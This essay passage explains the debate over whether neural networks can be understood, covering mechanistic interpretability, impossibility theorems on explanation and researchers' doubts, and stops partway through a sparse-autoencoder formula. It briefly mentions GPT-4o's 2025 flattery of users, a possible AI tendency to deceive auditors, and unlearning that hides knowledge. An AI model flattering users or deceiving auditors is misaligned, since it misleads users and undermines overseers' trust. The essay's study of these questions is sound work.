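# How beliefs about whether AI can be understood affect what researchers, funders and the public do

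## The argument, and what "understanding an AI system" means

Researchers who build modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems commonly say that nobody fully understands how those systems work. Some treat this as a hard scientific problem, while others speak as if it had no solution. One argument holds that speaking in the second way is itself harmful, because people who hear that nobody can ever understand AI will put less work and money into understanding it and demand less oversight, meaning outside checks on AI developers and systems by regulators, auditors, courts or the public. The argument makes claims about both machines and human psychology, and it depends on the word "understand", which researchers use in several different ways.

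### Why a network's numbers are hard to read

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes one number on. A lender might use such a network to decide on loans. The network would take in numbers such as an applicant's income, debts, missed payments and months at the current address, and produce a score. One neuron might compute 0.8 times the income, minus 1.3 times the debts, plus 0.2 times the months at the current address, then pass on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Anyone with a calculator could check that step, but no neuron carries a label such as "risk of default", and the score depends on a great many neurons at once.

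A training program, not a person, set the 0.8 and the 1.3. Engineers give the program past cases with known results, and it repeatedly adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match those results as closely as possible. Developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. In ordinary software, a reader of the code can find the line that a programmer wrote to refuse applicants with unpaid debts. A trained network has weights instead of such a line: over 60 million in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and billions in today's language models.

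People therefore often call a neural network a black box, meaning that an observer can see its inputs and outputs but does not know how it works inside. In an explainer for Stanford's business school, Legge (2026) gave loan applications, hospital beds and job screening as places where this causes trouble. The phrase is slightly misleading, because a lender can print out every weight and intermediate number in its model but has no way to read them. The model may also be a black box to a refused applicant for a different reason, which is that the company may keep it secret, though a court order can force the company to disclose it.

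Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it gives the outputs it does. Sharkey and colleagues describe three threads of this research. In the first, researchers build models simple enough to read from the start, such as small decision trees. In the second, they try to explain why a large network made a particular decision. In the newest, mechanistic interpretability, they try to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations into parts a person can follow, to explain how it solves a whole class of problems. Practitioners compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess, for instance by switching the part off and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

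This sometimes works completely, at least on small systems. One small network learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, whereas people do such sums by carrying. Researchers recognised the method only after the network had learned it.

Breaking a large network into parts has been harder. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so that each neuron is part of many patterns. If so, examining neurons one by one won't identify the concepts, and for some years much of the field has instead trained a second network,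 usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the patterns.

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers disputed how tangled neural networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in one language model have one main job (a neuron's positive and negative sides count as separate poles). In 2023, a project he began at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90 percent figure as preliminary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which could then tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

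Some of the apparent incoherence of neurons may come from studying what activates them rather than how they affect the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it pushes the model's output towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

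A model can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000, even though the largest used a smaller share of its neurons. Someone with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest model would still have about 286,000 labels to read for one token.

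### Four things people call understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. This is sensible for an engineer, but it combines abilities that a person can have separately, as a refused credit application shows.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Suppose that a large neural network had produced the rating.

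**Predicting behaviour** means saying what the system will do with cases nobody has yet given it. A clerk who has watched ten thousand ratings might guess the next one correctly nineteen times in twenty without knowing how the network produces it. But the clerk's skill may fail when an unusual applicant turns up, and unusual cases are usually the ones that matter. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that people almost always want to know what a system would do in circumstances they have not observed, rather than to understand one fixed piece of behaviour at one moment. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) raised the same concern about the Goodfire results, asking whether the neuron descriptions would hold up on gibberish or on prompts written to trick the model.

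A model can also get good results for a bad reason. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), Aaron Bornstein's article in the science magazine Nautilus, describes a medical team in Pittsburgh that trained several kinds of model to identify pneumonia patients at risk of severe complications. The neural networks were the most accurate. But the team had also trained a model made of readable rules, and one of those rules was to send patients with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma appeared in the records to lower the risk. The researchers concluded that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. Someone could have learned to predict how the networks would classify asthma patients without discovering why the classification was wrong.

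**Tracing the cause of one output** answers the customer's own question: why was I refused? *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a formal version. Call the network $f$ and the customer's file $x^*$, and choose a measure $d$ of how much two files differ. The files within some distance $r$ of the customer's form a neighbourhood:

$$B_r(x^*) = \{x \in X \mid d(x, x^*) \le r\}$$

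A local explanation is a simple model whose outputs closely match those of $f$ inside that neighbourhood. "Two missed payments led to the refusal; with one, the answer would have been yes" could be such an explanation. It might be wrong about a self-employed applicant with no missed payments, whose file lies outside the neighbourhood. It might also be unfaithful, because a local explanation only has to match the outputs of $f$. A faithful explanation has to match how $f$ computes those outputs, not just sound plausible.

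The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for something similar. A company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The judges suggested that the company might meet the requirement by telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data.

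**Explaining the whole internal working** is a much bigger task. The formal counterpart of a local explanation is a global one, a simple model that matches $f$ on all the inputs for which people intend to use it. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain the steps $f$ itself takes, since a simple model with the same outputs may reach them by different steps. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski set about the highest possible standard when he told Nautilus that understanding AlexNet would take "some understanding of these 60 million numbers". Even an engineer who met that standard for the credit network could not simply pass the result on to the customer, because a complete account too long for anyone to read would be just another algorithm to them. The engineer might also still have to run the network to find out what rating a new applicant will get.

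**Changing the system reliably** needs little of the rest. The agency could retrain its network on new examples until it stopped marking people down for having recently moved house, and confirm this on test files, without anyone finding out where in the network the penalty had been. But the change might not last. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for making language models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Tracing a cause is also not enough to work out what to change. An engineer who knows that missed payments led to one refusal still doesn't know from this which weights to alter so that every other decision stays the same.

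### Five claims that sound alike

A person who says "nobody can understand AI" hasn't said which of these abilities is out of reach, or why. There are at least five possible reasons, and people often don't distinguish between them.

The strongest claim against understanding AI is that a proof rules it out. Such a theorem shows that no method can meet a precisely stated standard for every system the theorem covers. It does not rule out meeting a looser standard, or meeting the same standard for a narrower class of systems.

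A weaker claim is that the task is computationally infeasible, meaning that a method exists but no computer could finish running it. If the credit agency's form had 300 yes-or-no questions, there would be $2^{300}$ possible applicants, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever check the network's answer for each of them one at a time. But a cleverer method might handle whole groups of applicants at once, and anyone who claims infeasibility has to explain why no such method exists.

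The obstacle may instead lie in us, because the network's steps may not match any concepts that people have or could learn. Nautilus cites an old saying about the brain, that any model of how we see might have to be as complicated as the visual system it describes. The clock-arithmetic network looked strange at first but turned out to use mathematics that people already knew. On this view, a larger network's steps might not translate into anything people could understand.

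All of these are impossibility claims, meaning that no amount of effort, or none that people could ever make, would achieve the kind of understanding in question. The claim that understanding is not attainable in time is a difficulty claim, meaning that the work would succeed if people had long enough, but they don't. The last of the five is a value claim, meaning that the understanding may well be attainable but is not worth pursuing because other work would do more good.

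The two lead to different practical advice, because extra effort is the obvious response to a deadline but useless against a proof of impossibility.

Real statements do not always fit a single category. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that polices lenders, warned that some complex models make it "difficult—if not impossible" to identify accurately the reasons for refusing credit. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* page. The warning is plainly about tracing the cause of one output, but it combines a claim of difficulty with a claim of impossibility. A footnote suggests the agency meant that lenders can use tools that approximate a model after the fact but may have no way to check the approximation. That comes closest to a claim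 of infeasibility, although the agency cites no result showing that the check is infeasible.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made a value claim in a 2015 blog post that Nautilus quotes. He argued that with enormous datasets researchers could resist the urge to interpret and "place faith in empirical success", because insisting on interpretability might keep models from reaching their full potential. He also doubted that researchers agree on what "interpretability" means, which would make the goal unclear but not necessarily unreachable.

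The third statement is about deadlines. It comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who worried that AI is advancing so quickly that "we might not have even this much time".

### The six premises

With those distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some influential statements say or imply that nobody can understand AI.
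2. The evidence supports only the claim that understanding AI is hard.
3. People who think a goal unattainable try less than people who think it hard.
4. Researchers and funders behave this way.
5. Citizens and lawmakers do too, and so they ask for less oversight.
6. Verdicts of impossibility have often been wrong.

Therefore, calling AI impossible to understand does avoidable harm.

Only premise 2 is about AI systems themselves, and the relevant evidence comes from mathematics and laboratory work on networks. Premise 1 is about what people say about AI. Premise 3 is a general claim about human motivation that doesn't depend on AI. Premises 4 and 5 apply that claim to particular groups of people, whose behaviour can be studied in AI or in other fields, such as medicine or climate policy. Premise 6 is about the track record of human forecasts, most of which is unrelated to AI. A good deal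 of the evidence therefore bears on the conclusion only indirectly.

Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 are meant to establish the harm, which is that people make the statements and effort and oversight fall as a result. This holds only if listeners come to believe what they hear and the lost research and oversight would have done some good. Premise 2 is meant to establish that the harm is avoidable. If it is false, a researcher who calls AI impossible to understand is telling the truth, and the withheld effort would have achieved nothing. Premise 6 gives even someone who sincerely believes the task is impossible a reason to hesitate before saying so.

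Premise 2 is also where the ambiguity of "understand" matters most, because the premise could be true of tracing one refused application and false of explaining every step inside a large network. A theorem that ruled out the complete explanation would not, on its own, be evidence about whether the Austrian customer could get a reason.

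## What has been proved about the limits of explaining AI

Two recent papers prove that for some AI systems no explanation can be both short and exactly right. Both measure an explanation by its length in bits. The example of an imaginary lender with a ten-question form shows why length matters.

### Counting the short descriptions

Suppose that the lender asks ten yes-or-no questions and then accepts or refuses each applicant. Applicants can fill in the form in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. A lending rule gives a decision for every one of them, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Now suppose that an explanation may take up at most 200 bits, which is about 25 characters of ordinary text. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes

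$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{200} = 2^{201} - 1$$

descriptions in all. Each picks out at most one rule, so fewer than one rule in $2^{823}$ has an exact description that short. Switching to another language for the descriptions doesn't help, because that only changes which rules get the short ones.

Some familiar rules are among the exceptions. The majority rule accepts anyone who answers yes to more than half of the questions. In the programming language Python, it takes eight characters to write, `sum(x)>5`. The parity rule accepts anyone with an odd number of yeses and is just as short, even though its decisions look chaotic to someone who doesn't know the rule. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, so nobody could explain the rule by listing the most important questions.

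Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a general version. An AI system is a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. The theorem is that if

$$K(g) < K(f) - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$. To see why, suppose that $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. The two would then be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. So $f$ would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is a contradiction.

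The proof is correct, but it comes close to restating what "shortest" means, and it doesn't rule out much. It is consistent with an explanation that fails on only one form out of 1,024. No algorithm computes $K$ in general, so nobody can just calculate that a particular network is too complex for a short explanation. The size of the network's weight file gives only an upper bound on $K$. The network that learned clock arithmetic, for example, had many weights, but its answers follow a one-line rule.

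### What a small error changes

Allowing the lender's explanation to be wrong on up to a tenth of the forms barely helps for a rule picked at random. Each description then covers every rule that differs from it on at most 102 forms. There are fewer than $2^{479}$ such rules, so all the descriptions together cover fewer than $2^{680}$ of the $2^{1024}$ possible rules.

Rao has a similar result that any short explanation of a random yes-or-no function is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The paper states this for explanations nearly as long as the full table of answers, which can't be right, because someone could copy three quarters of the table, guess the rest and be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length, so a random function has no good rough summary either, unless the summary is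 very long.

A rule with some structure can have a short explanation that is mostly right, even if it has no short exact description. Suppose that the lender follows the majority rule but reverses it for 50 arbitrary forms. There are about $2^{284}$ ways to choose the 50 forms, so almost none of the resulting rules can be described exactly in 200 bits. But the explanation "majority" is right on 95 percent of forms.

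Whether 95 percent is good enough depends on which cases make up the other 5 percent. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia study, a summary of the model that left out what it did with asthma patients would have been accurate for most people but missed the dangerous part. But if the 50 forms describe people who can't exist, such as someone who has held a job longer than they've been alive, ignoring them does no harm. Rao claims that a simpler explanation must have some error even on average, but that claim fails when the inputs the explanation gets wrong never come up.

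### Where trained networks fall

Unlike a typical random function, every trained network that anyone has run has a description much shorter than the full table of its outputs. No computer could store a decision for every way of filling in the credit agency's 300-question form, but the weights of even the largest network fit on ordinary disks. People need a description much shorter than the weights, though, and counting alone can't show whether one exists.

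Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect that a network often has a shorter description. A network that does well on cases outside its training data must have picked up some regularity, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. A random lending rule has no regularity, so someone who knew 1,000 of its 1,024 decisions would still have to guess the other 24. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise.

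They also concede that networks memorise some answers and sometimes rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. A large language model probably contains both general procedures and a huge number of particular facts, such as people's birthdays, that no formula generates. These facts make an exact description of the model long without making it hard to understand, just as a telephone directory is easy to understand even though it can't be compressed into a sentence.

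### A theorem about the task

Rao's theorem compares an explanation with the model, while Suzuki and Wang (2026) compare it with the task the model performs. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, they prove that four conditions can't all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They define these conditions as follows.

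- The environment is complex if correct outputs are hard to produce even for someone who has the input. The measure is $C(Y \mid X)$, the length of the shortest program that turns the input $X$ into the correct output $Y$.
- Performance is good if the AI gives correct outputs a high probability, $Q(Y \mid X)$. The measure is $-\log Q(Y \mid X)$, which is zero when the AI is certain of the correct output and grows as that probability falls.
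- An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the AI gives to every possible output.
- An explanation is interpretable only if it is short. Suzuki and Wang don't define interpretability any further, because all they need is that nobody can take in an excessively long explanation.

Write $|e_X|$ for the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with input $X$, $L$ for the largest number of bits a character can take up (seven for plain English text), and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the cases that come up. Then

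$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log(L|e_X| + 1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] + c,$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every AI. The second logarithm is small, so the inequality amounts to this: the AI's shortfall in performance plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the task. If the task is very complex, the other two can't both be small.

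The proof builds a program out of the explanation. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability the AI gives each output. A standard technique called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding then assigns each output a code word, with shorter ones for likelier outputs. An output with probability 1 in 1,024 gets a code word of about ten bits. The explanation and the code word together are enough to reconstruct the correct output, so they form a program for it, and their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

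For example, suppose the shortest program for a correct output is 10,000 bits long and the AI's code word for it is 1,000. The explanation then needs about 9,000 bits, or roughly 1,300 characters, which is less than a page.

That number is modest because any output can be produced by a program that prints it, so for a single input the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. For a yes-or-no decision on a loan, it requires almost nothing. The explanation "refuse, with certainty" wouldn't satisfy the applicant, but it counts as completely faithful for that one refusal because it gives the right probabilities.

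Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of a whole system, which must be about as long as the explanation for any single input. This extension adds little, but the same proof gives a more demanding result when applied to a long list of cases at once. All 1,024 of the lender's forms can be treated as one input and all 1,024 decisions as one output. If the correct decisions follow no pattern, the shortest program for the list is about 1,024 bits long, as in the counting example, and a complete explanation of a lender that makes every decision correctly must be about that long too. For a million forms, the explanation might need a million bits if the correct decisions follow no pattern, but only eight characters if they follow the majority rule.

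The inequality also doesn't limit explanations where correct outputs vary at random, like rolls of a die. Even a perfect AI can't give such outputs a high probability, and that loss of performance can account for the whole right-hand side. So the theorem restricts explanations only where the correct output is predictable but has no short derivation. The paper's example is a single patternless string that is always the right answer. Any complete description of an AI that reliably produces the string has to contain it. In practice, the closest case is a stock of arbitrary facts, such as a telephone directory.

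It is unclear how much of what chatbots and image generators do is like this, and Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real task. They hypothesize that language is complex in their sense. Their reason is that nobody managed to generate good text until large language models arrived. This is good evidence that short programs for writing are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exist. Although the theorem is proved, its application to today's large models remains a conjecture.

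They show convincingly that nobody can read a model's weights. The weights and code are already a completely faithful explanation of the model. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so even a small model with a billion weights would take four years to read. But the theorem doesn't establish that the shortest faithful explanation is anywhere near that long.

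Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers and regulators should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Many people had already reached this view without a theorem. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) calls the hope of completely explaining algorithms vain, and recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose cartographers made a map as big as the empire, which later generations found useless. The story supports giving up on exact copies, but it's an odd reason for pessimism, since maps are useful because they leave things out.

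*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) treats Rao's theorem as a trade-off between capability and explainability, then makes the stronger claim that the valuable part of a language model is identical to the unexplainable part. Neither theorem supports this claim. A short explanation of a complex model has to fail somewhere, but it might fail on the model's recall of birthdays and succeed on its reasoning. The paper also grants that identifying local features and circuits has considerable scientific and safety value.

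### Systems that have to be run

A system can have a complete, exact and short explanation and still be hard to predict. The usual examples are cellular automata. A simple one is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a table with eight entries defines the whole system. For some of these tables, including one called rule 110, there seems to be no general way to find out what the row will look like after a million steps except to carry them all out.

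The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility and suggested that it makes complex systems so hard to model and understand. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between, but an irreducible system has no such shortcut. If large AI systems are irreducible, researchers can't predict what they do any faster by studying their internals than by running them. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Wolfram has also argued that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of irreducible processes.

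This argument is weaker than the theorems because nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible in the relevant sense. Complicated-looking behaviour isn't enough to prove it, as the parity rule shows. Running an AI system is also often a good way to predict what it will do. A developer can copy a model and try a test case in a sealed environment, whereas a weather forecaster can't run tomorrow's atmosphere in advance. But such tests only cover the cases somebody thinks to try, and their results may not hold if the test differs from the real situation in some way that matters.

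A direct objection is that irreducibility concerns exact prediction, which people rarely need. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped neighbouring cells into "supercells", looked at the row only every few steps, and checked whether the supercells followed a simple rule. They found groupings that worked for automata in every one of Wolfram's classes, including the complex ones. *Prediction* (2010) reports that even Rule 110 became relatively simple and predictable. Similarly, each of the roughly $10^{25}$ air molecules in an office follows a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet anyone with a thermometer and a heater can predict the temperature.

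Coarse descriptions don't always make a system predictable. Grouping cells makes a system smaller, but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the smaller system may itself be irreducible. In a longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they asked whether systems whose long-run behaviour no algorithm can settle might still have predictable coarse versions. The coarse version also has to keep the information that people care about. Knowing that a model refuses about 12 percent of applicants might satisfy a lender's regulator, but it is no use to a person the model refused. Nobody yet knows whether a coarse description can capture more worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive auditors, or whether they can only be predicted by following the system in full detail.

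### Concepts that people might be unable to learn

Even a short explanation that predicts well would be useless to people who couldn't grasp its concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of concepts that a machine can use but people lack. Some are merely unfamiliar, and a good explanation could teach them. Others might affect what the machine does but be impossible to translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts", and if a model depends heavily on them, the whole project of interpretability may be flawed.

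Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this won't happen. In the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as it falls within some "explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have enough time, well-made explanations and aids such as external memory. The principle is close to the physicist David Deutsch's idea that perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand whatever another such mind understands, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.

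Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They also leave others to define the complexity class and work out how to measure "most", so nobody can currently prove or refute either form. The weak form matters more in practice. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true, and that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider working on something else. The strong form could be false without undermining most of the field's work, for example if one important behaviour of a model depended on an alien concept but people could understand all the others.

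Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask how anyone would find out whether a model uses distinctions that have no adequate human counterpart, which they call "xeno-representations". They also formally argue that some properties of a network have no finite description. They treat the network's internal state as a set of real numbers, which allows infinitely many possible states, and they count any collection of those states as a property. Cantor's theorem then implies that there are more properties than finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or code.

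This is true, but it is equally true of the points along a wooden ruler, so it doesn't show that networks contain alien concepts. The argument doesn't separate humans from machines either, because no being that communicates in finite descriptions can express a property that has no finite description. Real networks also store their numbers at limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and a long enough list could describe any property. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and shift to a claim about how long the descriptions would be. They also accept that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that a network never uses, and they treat whether trained models contain xeno-representations as an open empirical question.

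Pierucci and colleagues' argument about research methods is stronger. Researchers usually look for a concept inside a network by starting with one they can name, such as refusal or sentiment, and collecting examples of it, so they tend to find concepts they already have names for. A long record of finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that there are no unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for structures that researchers can locate repeatedly, that change the model's behaviour when altered, and that no available description fits well.

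A structure could meet all of these conditions and still be one that people just haven't worked out yet. The clock-arithmetic network might well have met them until somebody recognised the Fourier transform in it. Demichelis discusses a simpler case, an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow around them. He compares it to the philosopher W. V. Quine's linguist, who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or something else. The classifier likewise had no information showing whether "wolf" meant the animal or the snow. Researchers can find out which it used by showing it a picture of a wolf on a beach. They can think of this test because they already have the concept of snow. If the classifier had relied on something they had no concept of, they wouldn't have known which picture to try.

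### What remains possible

Premise 2, that the evidence supports only the claim that explaining AI is difficult, has one exception. If a system performs well at a task that has no short solution, no account of its internal working can be complete, exact and short. This doesn't rule out a long account that many people divide between them, as engineers do with large programs, or a shorter one that is wrong in known and tolerable ways.

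Much behaviour is still predictable. The theorems allow short explanations that are nearly always right, and even an irreducible system may have coarse features that are easy to forecast. But no short explanation of a sufficiently complex system can be guaranteed to be right about every unusual case, and safety engineers may want that guarantee.

The results matter even less for tracing the cause of a single output. Rao argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold near one case rather than everywhere, and Suzuki and Wang's inequality requires almost nothing for a single refusal. The reason the Austrian customer was refused might be hard to find, and a company might give a false one, but neither theorem prevents a company from finding the true one.

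Changing a system reliably may not require concepts that people can grasp. Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a structure from interpreting it, and point out that researchers can switch a structure off or strengthen it and measure the effect without knowing what it represents. Doing this safely is harder, because someone who can't say what a structure is for will struggle to guess what else depends on it.

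Current work falls far short of all these limits, and no theorem explains why. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing methods as giving only partial explanations, and of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make language models interesting. It still calls mechanistic interpretability indispensable.

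## Doubts among interpretability researchers, and where their effort went

In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much effort. Two of the field's best-known teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, stopped treating a complete explanation of neural networks as their main goal. Their reasons are relevant to premise 1 (influential people say or imply that nobody can understand AI), and what they did next is relevant to premise 4 (researchers who believe this do less).

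### The case against taking networks apart

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, living things and minds. Such systems have a huge number of parts with many weak connections between them, and their important properties appear only when the parts act together. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from large patterns rather than from single neurons and circuits (groups of connected neurons that do a job together).

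Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph, is probably too short to capture what a leading model does, since the model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contained a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". A summary might keep the main patterns, but it would lose the odd cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

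The point about odd cases is a good one, as the asthma patients in Pittsburgh illustrate. The rest of the argument proves less than it seems to. One paragraph can't cover everything in a terabyte-sized model, much of which may be separate facts, but researchers don't need it to. Hinton's remark, like Suzuki and Wang's point about text generation, shows only that simple rules are hard to find.

Doubts based on the field's track record are harder to answer. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier. A 2020 paper that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values, so the maps can't have been showing what those layers had learned. In 2021, researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but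 the theme vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and the explanation got worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on all this work have been "roughly nonexistent".

They make a difficulty claim and then a value claim. They call it "likely intractable" to spell out a model's complete reasoning, and they want the field to get fewer resources, though they don't ask anyone to stop. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks helped develop this method, so he isn't a neutral judge. The method also involves looking inside the model, so a researcher who took the advice would still be doing interpretability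 in the broad sense. The essay is more pessimistic in places than its recommendation. It tells strategists to assume that mechanistic interpretability "will not work out", and someone who saw only the headline might well conclude that the whole field was hopeless.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, often meets people who go further and believe that interpretability "cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense". This is the first sceptical position he tries to answer in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In his experience, it usually comes from a belief that the best models must be the least readable, or that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things,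 which biologists are still trying to understand.

This reply is only partly convincing. Training produced the mechanisms, so having built a network doesn't help much in understanding it. Researchers do have far better access to a network than biologists have to a cell, because they can record every number in it, run it again and change one weight at a time. That makes experiments easy, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will combine into an explanation a person can understand.

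Potts also worries about sceptics' effect on the field. He has seen neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all go from unfashionable to central, and he fears "the damage I could do by steering people away" from a topic that turns out to matter. He would like to meet less scepticism and recruit more of his most capable colleagues. His worry is close to premise 4, and he is well placed to see such an effect, but he doesn't give an example of anyone who left or stayed away because of what a sceptic said.

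Potts acknowledges that safety is interpretability's weakest point. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would first pay for a massive amount of hostile testing, and invest in interpretability for the long term. Evidently, a person can put testing first without thinking that AI is impossible to understand.

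AI researchers in general were also pessimistic, at least about the near future. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its own decision-making in a way people can understand. Only 20 percent of those who answered gave this a better than even chance.

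The question covers one date and one kind of understanding, tracing the cause of an output, and it assumes the AI would do the explaining. Someone could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected researchers to solve the problem by 2035. The survey predates most of the dispute described here, and the result doesn't show whether the pessimists were less willing to work on the problem.

### Google DeepMind changes course

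The DeepMind team started out hopeful. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the second networks that researchers train to separate a model's tangled concepts. When a model reads a prompt, its neurons produce a long list of numbers called activations, written $a$. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list by a sum of patterns:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

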